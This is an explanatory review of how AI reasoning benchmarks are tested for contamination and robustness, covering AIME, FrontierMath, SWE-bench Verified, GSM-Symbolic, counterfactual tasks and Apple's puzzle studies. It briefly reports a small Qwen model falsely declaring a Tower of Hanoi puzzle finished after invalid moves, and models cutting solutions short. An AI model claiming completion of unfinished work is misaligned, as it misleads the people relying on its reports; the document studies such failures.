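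The researchers tested for contamination in AIME by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human candidates' results to allow for one year being harder. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, perhaps because it is less famous and so less likely to be in training data. Developers who advertised AIME 2024 scores were therefore probably overstating what many of their models could do on a new exam.

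The table gives the 2025 scores for the best model from each family, averaged over four attempts at each problem. BRUMO and CMIMC are competitions at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities. Project Euler publishes problems that usually require programming, so the models could run code on those.

| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Project Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
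| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 58.1% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 66.9% | 16.3% |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4% | 66.8% | | | |

GPT-5 led on every test, and its leads were by far the largest on CMIMC and Project Euler. On BRUMO the three models scored within two points of each other, so a reader who saw only those scores would have missed the larger gaps elsewhere.

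The models may have trained on some of these problems, which the method is meant to prevent. AIME and HMMT took place in February 2025, and all three models came out later. GPT-5 appeared in August, after all four competitions in the table. Balunovic and colleagues mark scores on their leaderboard when the model came out after the competition. Whether a model trained on the problems depends on when its training data ends and what the developer added afterwards, which outsiders can't check.

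Models that already existed when HMMT 2025 was held in February 2025 give better evidence. Those released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored below 10% on it. Scores rose sharply with o1 and later reasoning models, some of which were released before the competition. Memorization can't explain the gains made by those earlier releases, so reasoning models were better at new competition problems than the generation before them.

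However, the problems in a new competition aren't always completely new. The researchers searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easy, and the researchers think they had little effect on the results. Models can also be trained on decades of earlier problems that resemble the new ones. A good result is evidence that a model can solve competition problems it hasn't seen, but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

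The same rule about dates applies to results from 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, includes the AIME and HMMT problems from February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, so they can't have been trained on these problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could have been, since they came out in April 2026. *USA* (2026), which uses the same HMMT problems to test a training method, likewise says that using them reduces the risk of contamination only for models whose training data is older than the problems.

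Fresh problems can also become too easy. Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that competitions with short answers might be saturated as early as 2026. MathArena now includes Apex, which *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the best models of the time could not solve. Like Humanity's Last Exam, Apex is hard partly because its creators chose problems that models had failed. Its problems were also public before most 2026 models appeared, so a high score from one of those models could come from contamination. *ScienceArena* (2026) applies MathArena's approach to the sciences, using problems from the latest olympiads.

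### Who can see FrontierMath

A held-out test set is safe only from people who have no access to it. With FrontierMath, one of the developers had access.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI decided to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but can't show the problems to others without OpenAI's written permission.

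Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before revealing OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. Epoch AI asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get permission until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. According to *bruce's Shortform*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the version of the FrontierMath paper dated 20 December was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

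The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open with them. OpenAI had measured o3's record score itself, before the set of 50 problems existed.

In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. One reader urged it to get the agreement in writing. Epoch AI also argued that AI companies benefit from having tests their models have never seen. They do in their internal research, but they also benefit from high scores when they launch a model. A promise not to train on the problems also leaves a company free to choose between versions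 of a model by their FrontierMath scores, or to collect similar problems for practice.

The 50 problems allow only a weak check. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the 50 whose solutions it doesn't. If a model solved 60% of the 250 and 50% of the 50, the standard error of that ten-point gap would be 7.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. OpenAI also has the wording of the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

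A model can score very well on FrontierMath without its developer having the answers. Under the terms Epoch AI described, Anthropic had no access to the solutions, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026 and beat GPT-5.5 on Tier 4. OpenAI may still have benefited from its own access, especially in the early results for o3.

Another drawback of private tests, Balunovic and colleagues point out, is that outsiders can't verify the results. Outsiders also can't check the problems for mistakes. If FrontierMath had been public, other people might have found some of its errors before Epoch AI did in 2026.

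### Whether private tests last longer

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, because models can memorise public questions. They found no meaningful difference between the two groups on their saturation index, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak evidence. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The index also measures how close together the top scores are at one moment, so it can't show directly that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

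A more basic problem is that saturation and contamination are different things. If models get better at mathematics, their scores will rise on both private and public tests. A private test can therefore saturate as fast as a public one and still be more trustworthy, because a high score on it is less likely to come from memory. The finding is a reason to doubt that private tests will stay difficult, but not a reason to make them public.

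### How OpenAI turned against SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 tasks, each describing a bug in an open-source program. The model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests that will check its fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 from the larger SWE-bench, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed faulty ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the tests were faulty, and the models had seen some of the solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

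OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, such as fixes for two other bugs.

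The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 often failed and so were more likely to be faulty. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that fixed every issue correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%, so the top score of 80.9% was already close to that limit.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django, the program being repaired, had added this option around version 4.1. The model therefore got the point for knowing what the real programmers had done, not for working out a repair. Knowing a program's history is closer to ordinary study than to cheating, and an experienced Django programmer might have known about the option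 too.

OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in models from all three developers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original repair, and up to 15 turns to draw out anything GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, all three tested models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description.

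Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others that the models had seen the questions before. GPT-5.2 described a repair that skips a database query when the username is missing, but its prompt had said that there should be no query in that case, so a good programmer could have guessed most of the repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a repair when given little more than the task's ID. Both results are very hard to explain unless the models had seen the material in training.

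OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks rather than better programming. It did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to each score, so the evidence shows contamination in all three families but not how it affected their ranking. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it also reported the problem in its own model, which makes the finding more credible.

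OpenAI instead recommended the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro. The same search found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But the tasks are public, so models trained later may have seen more of them.

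## Changing the wording, the rules or the length of a problem

Researchers can check whether a model is reasoning by making controlled changes to problems it already solves, which takes less work than writing a new test like GSM1k. A change that leaves the reasoning intact should make little difference to the accuracy of a model that works out its answers. Accuracy should fall if the model has instead learned the original wording, or a procedure that works only under the usual conditions.

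Such a test is only as good as the tester's grasp of what the change does to the problem. In the problem about Beth's cookies, four batches of two dozen shared among 16 people gave each person 6. A tester could alter it in several ways:

| Change | Example | Reasoning needed | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Beth becomes Tom | The same | The model relied on recognising the text |
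| Numbers | Six batches, so 9 cookies each | The same steps with new arithmetic | The model remembered the answer, or its arithmetic is weak |
| Irrelevant fact | Five cookies are smaller than the rest | The same, once the fact is ignored | The model turns every number into a calculation |
| Extra step | 16 cookies burn, so 5 each | One more step | Little by itself, because the problem is harder |
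| Rule | A "dozen" means 10, so 5 each | The same steps under an unusual condition | The model's procedure is tied to the usual condition |
| Length | The same procedure, repeated many times | More of the same | The model slips, loses track or gives up |

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem is the clearest test because it barely affects the difficulty. Adding steps or length makes a problem harder for anyone, even a person who reasons well but occasionally makes mistakes.

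### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, then ran 25 models on them. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

The table shows the four OpenAI models and two of Google's Gemma models, which are small, downloadable models related to Gemini. The paper has no results for Gemini or Claude.

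| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
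| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the model's range on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions may have been in the training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Some of these changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, though. GPT-4o lost a tenth of a point and o1-mini gained 1.5. For o1-preview, scores on the 50 new tests had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and its original score was 1.8 standard deviations above their average. If the original questions were simply another version of the test, a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time. Gemma 2 9B's drop of 7.9 points is much harder to explain by chance.

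Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Critics objected that a score on 100 questions is uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't accept those assumptions.

The results from the 21 models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models took the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would do worse on the new versions. The new versions do have slightly more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic with numbers this size is not the problem, since the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

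Changing the names and numbers had very little effect on the scores of OpenAI's stronger models, which agrees with the GSM1k results. Several of the smaller models had probably learned something specific to the published questions.

### Extra steps and irrelevant facts

One of the templates is a problem about the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The version with two added clauses has a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which lower the price to $18.

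Mirzadeh and colleagues took the falling scores on these longer problems as a sign of pattern matching, partly because accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose. That inference is weak, because a discount that applies only above a threshold is harder than an ordinary step, and every step is another chance to make a mistake. The result for o1-preview is more informative, because it shows that a model trained to reason at length could handle the added steps. It scored 92.7% without the extra clauses and 94.0% with two of them.

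Adding irrelevant facts caused much larger drops in accuracy. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Compared with versions with only new names and numbers, accuracy fell by 15 points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and 57 for Gemma 2 9B.

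The researchers then put eight solved versions of the same question into the prompt, all without the irrelevant fact. Several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

The kiwi answer is plainly a mistake, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Other questions are less clear. One is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. People who are used to school problems, in which every number normally matters, might do the same. The low scores reflect some bad reasoning and some reasonable guesses about what was being asked. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any schoolchildren.

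All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The same test could easily be run on a 2026 model, but a good result would be hard to interpret because Apple published the templates and the generated questions, and newer models may have trained on them.

### Does rewording matter less as models improve?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that sensitivity to wording mostly disappears once a model has mastered a task. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, including MMLU and GPQA, and gave nine models 24 versions of each question. The versions paraphrased the question, changed the worked examples or the temperature, or added random characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 of its answers matched.

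Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the easiest dataset, models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews.

Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give consistent answers. But if a model with 96% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 24 versions right only about 38% of the time. The models did far better than that, so they must have failed repeatedly on the same few reviews and got the rest right however the prompt was worded.

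Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that OpenAI's two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a test of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. This result casts doubt on their conclusion that researchers could pay less attention to this kind of consistency because it should improve along with accuracy.

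The nine models did not include closed ones, such as Claude or Gemini, because of the cost. The researchers did reuse older data on questions about tables, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% and were almost equally consistent, at 56% and 57%. The study covers only changes that keep the meaning. It suggests that paraphrasing GSM8K would now reveal little about the leading models, but an irrelevant fact or a new rule could still cause errors.

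### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess, drawing and music. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, the Google model that came before Gemini.

The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 25 and 36, a person adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so they write 2 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. Children learn the same method for base 10, where the answer would be 61.

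A model might fail because it doesn't understand what "base 9" means, so Wu and colleagues also asked each model for the number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but doesn't require adding. The table shows accuracy when models worked step by step, with this counting check in the last column.

| Model | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 | Counting in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
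| GPT-4 | 98.2% | 60.2% | 38.6% | 56.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 2.7% | 17.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 98.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 47.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |

Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 could count in base 9 only about half the time, so their failure to add in it is weak evidence of how well they can add. GPT-4's results are clearer because it could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10. Its skill seems to have depended partly on how often such sums appeared in its training data.

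GPT-4 also did worse on other tasks when the rules or premises changed. It judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy under the normal rules. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, it got 53.6% of 400 openings right, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, although it could always say where the pieces stood. On logic problems, its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

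Some of the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but the added difficulty can hardly explain a fall from 98% to 39%.

Wu and colleagues also found that putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9, and to 99.9% in base 8. They emphasise the gap that remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, but the improvement seems at least as important, because 16 examples can't contain the answers to a thousand new sums. GPT-4 could apply the general method but often didn't without examples. Wu and colleagues treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. They also found that models that did better under the normal rules usually did better under the altered ones,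 so the ordinary scores were not meaningless.

People would probably also make mistakes at first when adding in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules with limited time, but suggest that they could adapt if they had long enough. The study has no human scores to test this, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's drop is specific to language models.

### Invented languages

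Wu and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses when the rules change. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) later tested whether any ability remains when familiar patterns of text are useless or misleading. "Stochastic parrot" is a common name for a system that only recombines such patterns. The researchers described invented languages to GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 and two open American models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, without examples of correct output.

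In one task, GPT-4o was given a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When it was told to write an ordinary English story, those pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in its typical output. When it was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and that it should write a story in that language, the share was 57%. Both prompts contained the same list, so GPT-4o wasn't just repeating what it had seen in the prompt.

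The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying it unchanged gives the wrong meaning. A correct translation had to follow 15 or more such rules at once. Qwen3 occasionally produced an exactly correct translation when thinking was on. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for parts of their prompts and answers and found nothing relevant. An exact match is therefore good evidence that the model had represented the rules in some abstract form.

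The models were far from reliable. The harder translation task replaced letters with numbers and punctuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the correct answer was typically 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models form abstractions, and say that this doesn't demonstrate reasoning.

Models that struggled with the invented languages, or closely related models, had scored highly on GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag. Zimmerman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity. This is the weaker part of their paper. Following 15 unfamiliar rules at once would be hard for most people who are good at school mathematics, so a model could fail at it even if GSM8K measured mathematical reasoning well. The finding is evidence against treating a high score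 as proof of general ability, but not against the narrower claims that a score might support.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most disputed altered-problem test changed only the size of the problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple paper, used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
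- Checkers Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. An actor can't be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The prompt contains all the rules, and a program can check every move. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They made the same comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model behind it, DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each size.

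On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well as those with thinking, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the versions with thinking did clearly better. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, though with thinking this happened at a larger puzzle size.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got larger, then fewer near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was most pronounced in o3-mini and less so in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

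Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) had already found the same pattern in a smaller study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, which used Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. The number of tokens o3-mini used peaked at grids of about 100 squares and then declined, but the other models they tested did not show this decline. Declining effort may therefore be specific to certain models. It can't be only a way of avoiding a long answer, because the solution to Tents is a single filled-in grid.

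In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi to carry out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one, and took it as evidence that the models can't reliably execute logical steps.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

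Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came largely from the experiment's design. Lawsen credited most of the writing to Claude Opus, a model from one of the criticized families.

Lawsen's clearest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Apple's researchers had included such cases in the original paper and counted every answer as a failure. They later restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a solvable case that takes only 11 moves.

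The objection about output length is only partly right. Each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks (8,191 moves) needs about 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not write out solutions to the largest puzzles in the original paper. Apple's researchers have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where a full solution needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

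The errors don't fit the explanation that models shorten their answers to save space. A model doing only that would give a correct but incomplete list of moves. With eight disks, however, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out the solution's 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens.

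This shows that the models had learned the method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise that almost certainly appeared many times in their training data, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. Apple's researchers had ruled out tools for a similar reason, comparing them to software that solves an integral for a student in a mathematics exam. Together, the two papers show that the models of early 2025 were much better at producing a procedure than at carrying it out by hand many times without a mistake.

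### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable solver will usually fail at a task with enough steps if one mistake ruins the whole attempt. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a small Qwen model made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, when it reported that it had finished, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

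If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a solution of m moves with probability p^m. For 10 disks, m is 2^10 − 1, or 1,023. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of success is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. The table gives the chances at three levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | 99.3% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
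|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 17% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

Every column describes a solver with constant ability, yet the first column falls from 80% to 3% as four disks are added, which would look like a collapse on a graph. This is close to one of Apple's results, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

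The calculation also shows that the collapse point is a poor measure of progress. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model has to halve its error rate to solve the puzzle with one more disk. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would get only about three disks further.

Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from how it picks its words. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but accumulating errors could still be the cause, because a model can make mistakes without that randomness.

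Other results are harder to explain by the accumulation of errors alone. If errors typically appear by about move 40, accuracy per move is only about 98.3%. A model that accurate would solve five disks about 59% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. It also got through more than 100 moves on 10 disks but failed before move 50 on 12. So its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles, perhaps because it lost track of more disks or stopped checking its work.

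The explanation fits the shorter puzzles less well. Accuracy collapsed on Checkers Jumping at 24 moves and on River Crossing at 11. A solver that got each move right 99.3% of the time would complete these puzzles 84% and 93% of the time. At least in River Crossing, the models must have had trouble finding the right moves, not just making a long series of them without a mistake. Apple's researchers suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

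The design of *LEAD* (2026) could separate these causes. It supplies the strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and asks the model to write down the position after every move. Checking each step can then show whether the model chose a bad move or recorded the position incorrectly. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so it has no long history to track.

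### Newer models on the same puzzles

Apple's paper did not include Gemini. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of its puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle size 10 times.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. This removed the limit on output length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. They conclude that output limits were not the whole cause. They also see a limit in the model's reasoning, but their test doesn't establish that, because splitting the solution into stages leaves the total number of moves the same and small errors can still add up. Two copies of the model working together did worse, failing from four disks onwards. The copies mostly made legal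 moves but got stuck in loops.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four when the researchers used only solvable cases. It also had little trouble with boats for two, the size Apple had used for the three-pair puzzle that the models it tested could not solve. The early failure was therefore a weakness of those particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

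The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the length of a solution is a poor guide to how much reasoning it takes. In a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. That takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 moves, all following the same pattern. The hardest cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro were four and five pairs in a boat for three, which have far fewer possible solutions.

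The evidence for models released since then is mostly indirect. Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem still needs checking. An OpenAI model's solution to an open mathematical problem in May 2026 is more persuasive. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved it in a single attempt. Solving a research problem normally takes many connected steps, so a model that was generally unable to sustain long reasoning would have been very unlikely to succeed. The result doesn't show that the same model could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, because a long mathematical argument doesn't have to repeat one mechanical operation a thousand times.

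## Checking the steps as well as the answer

Altered problems reveal a model's method only indirectly, through changes in its accuracy. Researchers can also read the steps a model writes to catch wrong methods that give right answers. A pupil asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out both 6s and get 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the shared digit also works on 19/95 and 26/65, so the pupil could get full marks on a short test, even though the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6.

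Suppose another pupil copies 1/4 from a neighbour, then writes that dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4. Steps are valid if each one follows correctly from what came before, and faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. This pupil's steps are valid but unfaithful, because the answer came from the neighbour. The pupil who crossed out the 6s wrote invalid steps, but they were faithful because they showed where the answer came from. A teacher who read both pieces of work would notice the invalid crossing-out but not the copying.

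### Early checks on simple logic

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, used a program to check models' reasoning steps on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic problems. A typical problem might state that every cat is a plant, that every plant can fly and that Tom is a cat, then ask whether Tom can fly. The statements contradict the real world, so general knowledge doesn't help, and some are irrelevant to the question. A program generates new problems for each test, so models are unlikely to have memorised them.

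One study compared leading models from December 2023 and August 2024, using about 300 problems for each prompt. Without instructions on how to reason, GPT-4 got 83% right and the later GPT-4o got 93%. But GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens. When the prompt asked for steps and included a worked example, GPT-4 scored 94% and GPT-4o 93%. Gemini Pro, from 2023, did no better than guessing without instructions and scored at most 77% with any prompt.

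McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that progress in reasoning had stalled, and that almost all the improvement since GPT-4 came from models writing out steps without being asked. The evidence for the stall is weak because GPT-4 reached 99% with its best prompt, which left later models almost no room to improve. OpenAI also introduced o1, its first reasoning model, the month after the August tests.

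One program checked the steps by converting each sentence of a model's answer into a standard form and looking for every step of the correct proof. Answers that contained all the steps were more likely to be right. But the program ignored extra steps, so an answer could pass even if it included a false statement. This method also needs a known proof for comparison. A hard mathematics problem may have many proofs, so a person has to read the one the model writes.

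### Experts mark olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. The olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Four judges marked the proofs, with two judges for each problem. All four had been members of a national olympiad team or finalists in the selection for one.

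The researchers also gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to mark the same proofs. The table shows the average marks out of 42 for the models from the three families and for the highest scorer, a DeepSeek model.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
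| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks on the olympiad, compared with 87.5% on AIME 2025, where only the final number counts. Part of the gap comes from difficulty, since the olympiad is for students who have already done well on AIME. Scoring the same problems both ways would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of grading the proofs, but nobody did that here. The judges' notes still leave little doubt that the models wrote bad proofs.

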